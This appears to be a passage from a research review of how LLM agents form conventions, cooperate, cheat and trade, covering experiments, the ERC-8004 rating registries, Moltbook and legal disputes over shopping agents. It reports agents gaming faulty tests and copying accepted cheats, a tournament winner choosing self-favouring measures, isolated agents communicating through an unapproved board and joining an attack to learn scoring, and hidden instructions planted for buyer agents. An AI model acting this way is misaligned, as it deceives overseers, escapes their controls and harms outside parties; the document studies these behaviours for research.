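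Groups settled on one letter more often than the other, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 at first chose each about half the time. Agents that failed to match their partner usually switched to the other letter. But after two failures, agents that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. This difference gave M an advantage by the third interaction, and later successes reinforced it. Testing one agent by itself would not have revealed the bias.

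Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. An operator can create agents cheaply, so a Sybil attack could easily supply a minority of 2%.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models might have simply reproduced the known result about naming games from their training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this concern may undermine some experiments but does not rule out real group dynamics, which differed between models in their results.

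In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the game with twelve open models, ten of which formed conventions. He found that a shared preference for certain names explained much of the agreement. When he gave each agent the list in its own random order, seven of the eight models he tested still agreed every time, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. They therefore seem to have negotiated somewhat once the easy cue was gone.

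These results may not apply to agents with different owners. Every group in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, and models from different developers may not share the preferences that made agreement quick. If most agents in a market use the same model, its developer may effectively choose the conventions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a follow-up study that simulated larger groups and found that, above a certain size, every group that agreed settled on the same word.

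### Cooperating when cheating pays

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early test of norms that agents could gain by breaking. In each round, one agent in a pair decided how much of its resources to give up, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so generosity could benefit a donor only if others rewarded it. A donor could see what its partner had last given, and what that partner's previous partner had given, up to three steps back. After twelve rounds, the richer half of the twelve agents survived, and newcomers received the survivors' strategies as advice. This continued for ten generations.

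Of the three models tested, all now long out of date, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, and only in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the theoretical result that honesty and universal cheating can both be stable. Good strategies could also spread more easily in this set-up than in a real market, where competing companies would have reason to keep theirs secret.

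More recent models cheat when nothing discourages them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play four games against each other with instructions to maximise their own points. All but the older GPT-4o nearly always cheated in one-off games. The researchers then tried several mechanisms to discourage cheating, including repeated play between the same players, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so honesty between repeated partners requires a δ of at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5. The 80% chance of another round put patient players well above that threshold, so they should have been able to cooperate.

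Language models playing with fixed partners achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. When partners changed every round and players could see each other's records, they achieved only 32%. Adding the records of their partners' earlier partners reduced this to 23%, although in theory that information helps players tell a cheat from someone who punished a cheat. Players with changing partners also cooperated less when another round was more likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Language models apparently don't weigh the future as the theory assumes, at least when they judge strangers.

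*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperate considerably more with fixed partners than with changing ones, whereas most of the smaller open models tested either cooperated heavily with both or cooperated more with changing partners. Bin Tareaf used the same payoffs as the earlier examples (5, 3, 1 and 0) and found average cooperation rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's rate by 58 percentage points. Results from one model and one set of instructions are therefore weak evidence of how agents behave in general.

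### A market with planted cheats

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, built a barter market for 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent made one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and send nothing back. The agents could always talk to each other. Starting in round 51 of 200, the researchers added programs that cheated in every trade, and there were 16 by the end.

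The table compares the mechanisms in this market with those that Tewolde and colleagues tested. Once both sides hand a trade to a mediator, the mediator carries it out for them, so neither can cheat.

| Mechanism | Tewolde and colleagues: share of the possible gain | Ng and Shen: honest agents' earnings compared with talk alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | Not tested |
| Public record of conduct | 23% to 32% | −9% |
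| Same partner each round | 59% | Not tested |
| Public record and freedom to drop partners | Not tested | +12% |
| Mediator | 70% | +29% |
| Contracts | 80% | −7% |
| Regulator with rising penalties | Not tested | +7% |
| Court that hears complaints | Not tested | −30% |
| Paying to punish others | Not tested | −43% |

Reputation performed poorly in both studies, even though the records were accurate. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the records covered only the last three rounds, but the researchers proved that this was enough for rational players to cooperate. Ng and Shen's scoring rule may partly explain the poor result in their study. Every agent started with a perfect score of 1, and each trade replaced a tenth of the score with the latest result. An agent that cheated in its first five trades would still have a score of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Friedman and Resnick's model suggests making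 newcomers earn trust instead.

The court also did worse than theory would suggest. The fee for a complaint was 1 point and a successful one brought 3 points in compensation, so victims could profit by complaining. According to Ng and Shen, they rarely complained, because of the fee and the fines for false complaints.

Contracts ranked first in one study but below talk alone in the barter market. There, agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each trade, and many refused because they saw the penalty for breach as a risk. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Contracts may therefore suit a few large orders better than thousands of small ones.

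Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. Before any planted cheats arrived, honest agents in the market with a court were already earning 35% less than those in the market with talk alone. They also attacked the mediated market with language models instructed to sabotage it. The first version of the instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, and the most damaging version lowered them by 13%. Such large swings in both directions make it hard to know how much harm the attack did.

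The most damaging attackers mentioned real trades, which honest agents could verify, and then added claims that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else.

A mediator needs to be able to verify what it delivers. In the barter market, the software could check whether a unit of a good had changed hands, but a mediator in the dataset order couldn't easily check whether the arrival times were genuine.

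Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if operators gradually replaced models that earned less with models that earned more. Cooperation almost disappeared when there was no mechanism to support it, but rose to nearly 100% with fixed partners, mediators or contracts. Competition between operators could therefore strengthen or destroy a norm, depending on whether honest agents already earn more than dishonest ones.

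### Paying to punish

Experimenters often study punishment with a public goods game. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally, so free riders do best. People contribute more when they can spend some of their own money to reduce a free rider's earnings.

AI agents have mostly failed to use punishment well. Bin Tareaf found that the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, and that the models that spent most on punishment tended to have the largest falls. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32. The agents punished the wrong players. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer,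 while Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished in 0.06% and became somewhat richer.

Agents also don't seem to think of this kind of punishment on their own. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write their own rules. In 30 runs, none proposed that members pay to punish each other, and any penalties they suggested were for an overseer or the software to impose.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which tested rules in a larger simulated society, agrees with Ng and Shen that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. It also describes an experiment by Anthropic in which competing agents organised a tournament to decide who should stand down. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself.

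Refusing to deal with known cheats is a more promising form of punishment because it also protects the agent that refuses, just as blocklists protected the email providers that used them. In Ng and Shen's market, letting agents drop partners was the second most successful mechanism.

### How cheating spread

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents respond to one another's cheating. Vaid fixed the methods and predictions in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six commercial models, with about 80% of the agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna.

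Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected, which counted as cheating.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a sentence in their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was absent.

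Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw the cheats, and 59 of those agents cheated too. Vaid suggests that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to cheat, while an accepted one also shows them that cheating is allowed.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. When the record contained one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning because the record already marked the cheat as accepted.

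Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But cheating spread on only one of the two problems he used, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the other.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

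These agents were teammates who could read each other's work, and their cheating took nothing from a trading partner. Companies rarely give competitors such access, but sellers in a public market can often see which products sell and get good ratings. If invented datasets visibly earned money, other sellers' agents might treat the sales as a sign that the practice is accepted, though Vaid's experiments did not test this.

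### How agents choose a seller

A seller has little reason to protect its reputation unless buyers compare sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents make these comparisons in a market simulated at Microsoft. Agents acting for up to 100 customers searched among up to 300 businesses, asked about their products, received offers and paid.

The agents chose the business that made the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third offer. The paper estimates that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If buyers behave this way, sellers gain more from answering quickly than from improving their products or keeping their promises.

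When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 4% with GPT-4o. Even with 100 results, most models contacted only a few businesses.

The researchers then had some businesses use fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, or hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may choose more carefully.

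The agents in this market did not learn from earlier purchases, so a business that lied about its awards lost no later sales. The experiment therefore shows how buyers behave before businesses have reputations.

### What the agents had to lose

The agents in these experiments had much less at stake than companies that trade, and most had little choice of partner.

| Experiment | What an agent could gain or lose | Who chose its partner |
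|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Points | Chance |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Resources and a place in the next generation | Chance, with no repeat meetings |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Points | The experimenters or chance |
| Ng and Shen | Points from consuming goods | The agent, among seven to nine neighbours |
| Vaid | Acceptance of its code | The experimenters |
| Bansal and colleagues | A simulated customer's money | The buyer, among businesses it found |

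These agents could not escape a bad reputation by changing names, or secretly create other agents to praise them. Reputation was therefore easier to maintain than it would be on the open internet, which makes its weak results more worrying. On the other hand, a company that cheats may face a lawsuit or lose long-term customers, and points in a game may not affect its agent's behavior in the same way.

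The experimenters also controlled every agent's instructions and the rules of the market. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, used this control directly on learning programs simpler than language models. A supervising system recorded the agents' interactions, traced harmful patterns to particular agents and changed those agents' rewards or behaviour. Compared with ordinary training, it typically reduced the share of interactions that broke the rules by about 12%. When agents belong to different companies, a supervisor would need permission to alter them, but a marketplace could still refuse to admit an agent or withhold its payments.

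## What deployed agents have done

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter writes agents' instructions or assigns their partners. The fullest record of these agents comes from the ERC-8004 public registries, where anyone can list or rate an agent. Further evidence comes from a social network for agents, emails that agents sent to strangers, a lawsuit over a shopping agent, and an attack that agents coordinated among themselves.

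### Who registered on ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues collected every event in the identity and reputation registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains, from the registries' launch in late January and early February 2026 to May 13, 2026. They also downloaded the files that the entries pointed to and recorded transaction fees and related x402 payments.

By then, people had registered 173,473 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and a service endpoint, an address where other software can reach the agent. That is about 12,000 agents. The count includes any service that an owner declared, so fewer may answer requests than the word "live" in the paper's abstract suggests. It may also leave out some working agents with badly formatted files, because the researchers accepted a file as valid only if one field matched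 the standard exactly.

More than half of the Ethereum entries had no file, and owners had registered nearly half of them in batches of up to 182. Most BSC entries had a file, but the files were often copies. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 entries, almost all on BSC.

Not all of this is suspicious. People may reserve an entry before their agent is ready, and some platforms register agents for their customers. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 entries and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. But a data buyer learns very little from finding a seller in the registry, because most entries don't lead to a working agent.

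### What the ratings measured

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
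| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Reviewers chose their own scales. Under the label "review", some apparently gave marks out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, some entered an agent's revenue, with values up to about 5,000.

The registry's summary function takes a plain average of the ratings that a user selects. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. The registry would have accepted a single rating of about −155,000, which would have brought that average down to zero.

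Limiting scores to a range of 0 to 100 would help less than it seems to, because most agents have few ratings. Among ratings that used roughly that scale, one extra score of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. The median cost of making or destroying a reputation was therefore the price of one rating, between $0.0027 and $0.055. At the lower price, on Base, a fraudulent data seller could buy nearly 15,000 ratings with the money from one $40 sale.

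The ERC-8004 specification warns that averaging ratings from all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and it requires users to choose whose ratings to count. It leaves more careful scoring to outside services. A few have begun to calculate their own scores, but Xiong and colleagues found no working system for judging the reviewers.

Ratings also rarely came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no link to a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses. The others could have tried a free service or paid from a different wallet. But 41% of the rated agents on Base had no registration file when the study ended, so it is unclear what their reviewers had tried.

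### How many reviewers were independent

A new wallet usually can't submit a rating until somebody sends it the blockchain's currency to pay the fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer's wallet, then who first funded that funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, even when their wallets were on different blockchains.

This method can flag innocent people. Two strangers who withdraw from the same exchange may both receive money from its wallet, and a platform may pay the first fees for all its customers. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges and give no error rate.

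The few ratings with payment evidence are another reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and 713 of those came from flagged reviewers. More than 600 of the 713 cited a real transfer, nearly always into an escrow account that one marketplace uses for all its jobs. The flagged reviewers may have paid their own agents to look like customers, or they may have been real customers whose wallets the marketplace had funded.

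Some of the behaviour is much harder to explain as innocent. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the wallets made another transaction afterwards. The main test would have missed these wallets because the operator sent the money through a smart contract. The test would also miss a cheat who funded each wallet from a different exchange.

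On BSC, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the blockchain's total, and most of the scores were exactly 70. Fraud could explain this pattern, but so could an automated service that tests agents and publishes the results. Among BSC agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings typically raised the score by 9 points, so the flagged reviewers weren't simply selling praise.

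Ethereum has the clearest signs of bought praise. Among rated agents there with a valid file and a service, the ones a buyer would be most likely to consider, 81% had ratings from flagged reviewers. When those agents also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged reviewers' ratings had typically raised their scores by about 16 points.

The exact percentages of Sybils are therefore uncertain. Even if many of the flagged reviewers are honest, the registry gives buyers no way to tell which ones. Agents' scores on different blockchains were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 for the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base.

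### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues propose a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide empty entries. They would give each label a fixed unit and range, and replace the average with a median or a similar measure that one extreme score can't move. They would also limit each reviewer's influence, because one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

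These changes are sensible but don't make lying expensive. A cheat can control a median with about as many false ratings as there are honest ones. Rated agents on Base had 4.3 ratings on average, so five false ones, costing 1.4 cents in total, would usually be enough.

Other proposals would make fake ratings more expensive. The registry could require each rating to refer to a completed payment or a verified task, and give more weight to reviewers who had spent more. A seller could still pay itself from a second wallet and keep the money, as the circular payments that Ling and colleagues found on Base suggest. This would be more expensive if the marketplace kept a fee from each sale. Reviewers could instead put up a deposit and lose it if a dispute showed they had lied, but someone would again have to judge the dispute.

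The last proposal is to limit the influence of each principal instead of each wallet, by grouping wallets that share a funder or a verified owner. Grouping by funder would treat many honest customers of one exchange as a single reviewer, while a careful cheat could avoid being grouped by funding wallets from several exchanges. Grouping by verified owner would work better, but it brings back the central issuer that Douceur thought necessary and ERC-8004 tries to avoid. The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposers and received comments, but they haven't tested any of the repairs.

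### Moltbook and its users

Moltbook is a discussion forum meant only for AI agents. It opened in January 2026 and had about 1.5 million accounts within about two weeks. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, reports that the security firm Wiz got into Moltbook's database and found that these accounts belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The database also contained about 1.5 million access tokens, which an intruder could have used to post as other people's agents. Moltbook says it has since fixed the vulnerability.

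Nobody knows how many of the accounts were really people. The forum had weak checks on who was posting, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people bypassed them to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for agents to read. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which almost certainly required software, but the study did not verify that every account it covered was automated.

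Even the real agents followed files in which their owners had set out the agents' beliefs, personality and posting habits. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), owners said they chose the material and direction but did not write each post.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate automated accounts from those that people were prompting. The posts that made Moltbook famous, including new religions and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from accounts with strong signs of direct human prompting. The automated accounts mostly left single comments. When one commented on another's post, the other almost never commented back. Such exchanges were 23 times rarer than on human social networks.

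Moltbook is poor evidence that agents develop norms on their own, because its agents rarely had a second exchange in which they could reward or punish each other.

### Emails from agents

In December 2025 AI Village, a public experiment that gives AI models real tools, asked its agents to carry out random acts of kindness. Nobody told them to use email, but they had an account. On Christmas Day one of them sent a message of appreciation to the programmer Rob Pike, after working out his address from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Pike's angry complaint spread widely online. According to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, he felt he had been spammed.

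Andrew Bonar, who co-founded emailexpert, argues that a message is almost certainly spam if no person decided to send it. Spamhaus instead defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, which in Bonar's view clearly covers these messages. M3AAWG, an industry group against email abuse, focuses on deception, such as lookalike domains. The agents used an ordinary Google account that passed authentication, but Bonar thinks they still broke M3AAWG's guidance because they imitated a human sender by checking that each message had gone out. This seems a stretch, since looking in a "sent" folder doesn't deceive the recipient.

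AI Village then changed the agents' instructions to stop them from sending unsolicited email. Public complaint worked here, as it had with Thuerk in 1978, because everyone knew who was responsible and that party had something to lose by continuing.

It is much less clear who was responsible for two emails that the security expert Bruce Schneier published in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* in September 2026. The sender of the first claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It said its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity or to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. According to the email, captchas, distrust of its network address, minimum account ages and slow payment processing stopped the agent, but identity checks never did.

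The agent complained in an email that websites treated it the same way whether or not it declared itself to be an AI, which gives agents a reason to hide that they are AIs. The point is reasonable, but the email isn't a reliable source of measurements. The agent wrote that Google accepted mail from its own server, but according to a note at the end, most providers did not, so the email had come through another service.

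The second email described a survey of 257 online communities that ask newcomers to fill in an application. Eight had added instructions meant for software, such as a sum that a person would ignore and a careless bot would answer. Administrators used this easy test to detect agents and turn them away.

One reader suspected that the sender was a person pretending to be an agent. Schneier replied that this was possible, though both messages read like AI writing. He didn't object to receiving them and said that people send him similar things. Some readers wanted websites to reward agents that identify themselves, and one suggested making them pay a tiny fee or solve a computing puzzle much like hashcash. Unlike Pike, Schneier and his readers knew of no operator they could put pressure on.

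### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Whether an agent must identify itself is also at issue in a lawsuit that Amazon filed in November 2025 against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon alleged that Perplexity committed computer fraud because Comet didn't disclose when it was shopping for a person. Amazon won an order in March 2026 to keep the assistant out of its customers' accounts, but an appeals court suspended the order and then cancelled it on August 4.

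The decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The court accepted that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. It concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the federal law against unauthorized access.

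The judges did not decide whether a shopping agent must identify itself. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that they limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in this case and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In comments he added to the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the customers themselves. He also thinks the law can't easily resolve the conflict between websites' need to keep out hostile software and their tendency to claim more control than they need.

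Amazon asked the appeals court for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed a new version of its complaint in the lower court on September 21. The new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers. At that point, no ruling in the case had required shopping agents to identify themselves.

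That same weekend, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords, and had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from the service.

Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to respect a store's decision not to deal with them. But an agent that operates openly is easier for Amazon to block. Gmail's requirements gave bulk senders a reason to comply, because they could expect Gmail to deliver their mail if they authenticated it. Amazon may have good reasons to refuse some agents, but operators are unlikely to identify their agents voluntarily if doing so usually gets them blocked.

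### An unapproved message board

Agents can also develop a shared practice that their operator opposes. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported on a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had run the month before. More than a thousand agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an unapproved message board, and many then joined an attack on an outside company. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

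The agents cooperated on a large scale without a common plan from their operator. This was probably closer to a convention than a norm, because each agent could benefit from what the others had learned and had little reason to stop cooperating. The agents also all worked for one company, much as the agents that copied each other's cheats in Vaid's experiments were teammates. Rival sellers would have less reason to share what they learned.

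### Why routine dealings are missing

Most of these cases became known because somebody was angry, went to court or investigated a failure. People have little reason to write about an agent that buys a good file at a fair price, so the public record can greatly overstate how often dealings fail. Suppose agents have a million dealings with each other, and one in a thousand goes wrong. If one failure in 100 gets reported, and one success in 100,000, the public will read about ten failures and ten successes. Half of the reported dealings will have failed, compared with 0.1% of all dealings.

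Some failures go unreported as well. A freight company may never discover that its arrival times were invented, particularly if its forecast was only slightly wrong. Counting published incidents therefore can't establish how often agents cheat, or even whether the published cases overstate or understate the problem.

Xiong and colleagues avoided much of this bias by collecting every entry in the registries, not just the ones that caused trouble. But they could see only what people had recorded on a blockchain, so companies that trade under private contracts don't appear in their data. They also don't know whether any buyer relied on a false rating or lost money because of one.

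Norms are especially hard to observe through reports of breaches, because a norm that works is rarely broken. If most sellers' agents already gave refunds for bad files, outsiders would see only the occasional refusal. Marketplaces and card networks could provide better evidence by publishing how many agent orders they handle, how many end in a dispute and how many of those disputes the buyer wins.

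## Which coordination failures the evidence predicts

Without figures on routine transactions, nobody can forecast how often agents will cheat each other. It is easier to forecast how attempts to stop cheating will go wrong, because companies that set up identity checks, ratings and blocking rules for agents face many of the same incentives as the people who ran email. Six predictions follow, along with the observations that would refute them.

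### Identity checks will follow costly abuse

A shop that demands credentials from agents immediately has to pay for software and loses orders from honest agents that have no credentials. The losses from abuse come later, and someone else may bear them. Shops therefore tend to wait, just as mailbox providers accepted unauthenticated bulk mail for years. Once checks are common, a cheat will get a valid credential if the credential costs less than the cheat can earn by using it.

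American banks may be at the start of this process. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that agents no bank had vetted were accessing customers' accounts, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and others were rushing to contain the risk. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that some agents tried to make transactions that violated the banks' policies. Built In's *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now* describes a similar delay at an open-source agent project, whose directory took in hundreds of malicious add-ons before anyone moderated it properly.

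Unlike email's designers, however, engineers built ways to identify agents before a large wave of fraud. These tools are still mostly optional. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google, which signs only some of its agent's requests, advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. A site also can't demand credentials only from agents if it can't tell which visitors are agents. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that an agent working in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer.

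The evidence that abusers will pass the checks comes more from email than from agents. IETF's *Hardware Email Attestation* (2026), an Internet-Draft, points out that email authentication proves nothing about the agent or device that composed a message. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, expects the same limit for agents, because identifying an agent isn't enough for a site to decide whether to let it in. There seems to be no public data on how many abusive agents carry valid credentials.

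This prediction would be wrong if most large shops required credentials before agents had caused substantial losses, or if abusive orders still rarely carried valid credentials two years after such a requirement.

### Adoption will wait for a few gatekeepers

An operator has little reason to pay for credentials while nearly every shop accepts its agent without them. A large enough shop or network can change that by refusing agents that lack credentials, as Gmail did with unauthenticated bulk senders. Power also became concentrated in website logins. OpenID Foundation's *How we got here* describes how OpenID let people log in with a web address of their own in 2005, with no gatekeeper, but almost nobody used it. Three or four companies now vouch for most consumer logins. The foundation blames the inconvenience of typing an address, so this case isn't evidence that anyone had to compel adoption.

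Large companies are already deciding which agents may use their services. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data, that Delta stops agents from booking tickets, and that JPMorgan and Charles Schwab keep them out of accounts. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Meta's. Most of these policies block agents or charge them. Gmail required senders to authenticate their mail, which any sender could do, but few of these companies have offered agents a similar condition for access.

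Small operators are likely to fare worst. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an operator that wants Cloudflare to recognise its signed agent must apply, follow Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare drops agents that become inactive. A purchasing firm that places forty orders a month might never qualify. When Amazon shut out Muse, Meta could turn to Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy for partnerships, but a two-person company could hardly do the same. Shopify's decision to open its network of shops to agents suggests that competition between gatekeepers may limit the damage.

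Companies may also adopt credentials for their own benefit. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, reports that the payments company Block already uses workload credentials and OAuth together in production. The prediction about adoption would fail if most agents that deal with strangers came to identify themselves while large shops, card networks and traffic filters still accepted agents that didn't. The prediction about power would fail if small operators won approval as easily as large ones.

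### Rival specifications will spread first

A company that waits for a standards committee may lose customers to one that doesn't, and every customer the faster company signs up makes its design harder to abandon. SPF became widely used in this way while the IETF was still undecided.

Web Bot Auth has followed part of the same path. According to Rijo's history of the protocol, Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began accepting signed requests that July. The IETF approved a working group in October, but the group didn't adopt the document until September 1, 2026. The protocol ran in production for about ten months while the group responsible for it had adopted no documents. Deployment came before the standard, but without rivalry, because Visa and Mastercard both built their schemes on the same signatures.

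The rivalry is greater over how agents should deal with businesses and prove their permissions. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes another open standard that Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others had begun to develop by October. IDC (2026) examines a proposal by the security company DigiCert, partly modeled on DMARC, to authenticate and control agents through DNS.

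Some rivals are cooperating. Google and Mastercard have donated specifications to a working group at the FIDO Alliance, according to AgentLair (2026), a vendor's blog. People from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Yahoo and Cisco similarly merged their designs before the IETF standardised DKIM.

Delegation between companies is the fairest test of the prediction, because no design for it is widely used yet. The prediction would be wrong if FIDO or the IETF published a design and most agents adopted it before two incompatible designs had each gained many users.

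### Responsibility will get lost along the way

Each company in a delegation chain may know only the company before it, and it has to pay for records that mostly help others. Suppose four companies handle an order and each keeps a usable record 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, the trail is complete in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). Open email relays caused similar confusion about who was responsible when recipients blamed a relay's owner for a spammer's message.

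Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that websites now deal with an intermediary instead of the user. It lists 14 problems that agents create for websites, including disputed purchases. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, explains why the site usually bears the cost. Cloudflare sells tools for these problems, so it has an interest in making them look serious. But the technology also separates agents from the users behind them. TinyFish's *the question that keeps getting deferred* notes that SPIFFE, which underlies many workload credentials, identifies a program by where it runs and does not represent delegation chains.

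Other rules keep responsibility clearer. The MCP specification forbids a server from forwarding a token it has received to another service, so an intermediary can't simply present someone else's permission as its own. TinyFish's *the token that learned to name names* points out that the rule covers an agent's connection to its tools but not its visits to ordinary websites.

Courts can also assign responsibility where the technology doesn't, as the appeals court did when it treated Perplexity's assistant as its user's tool. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), this means that an agent can't violate hacking law, but its user might. The ruling may not help assign responsibility for an agent in the cloud, because the operator's own servers would contact the shop.

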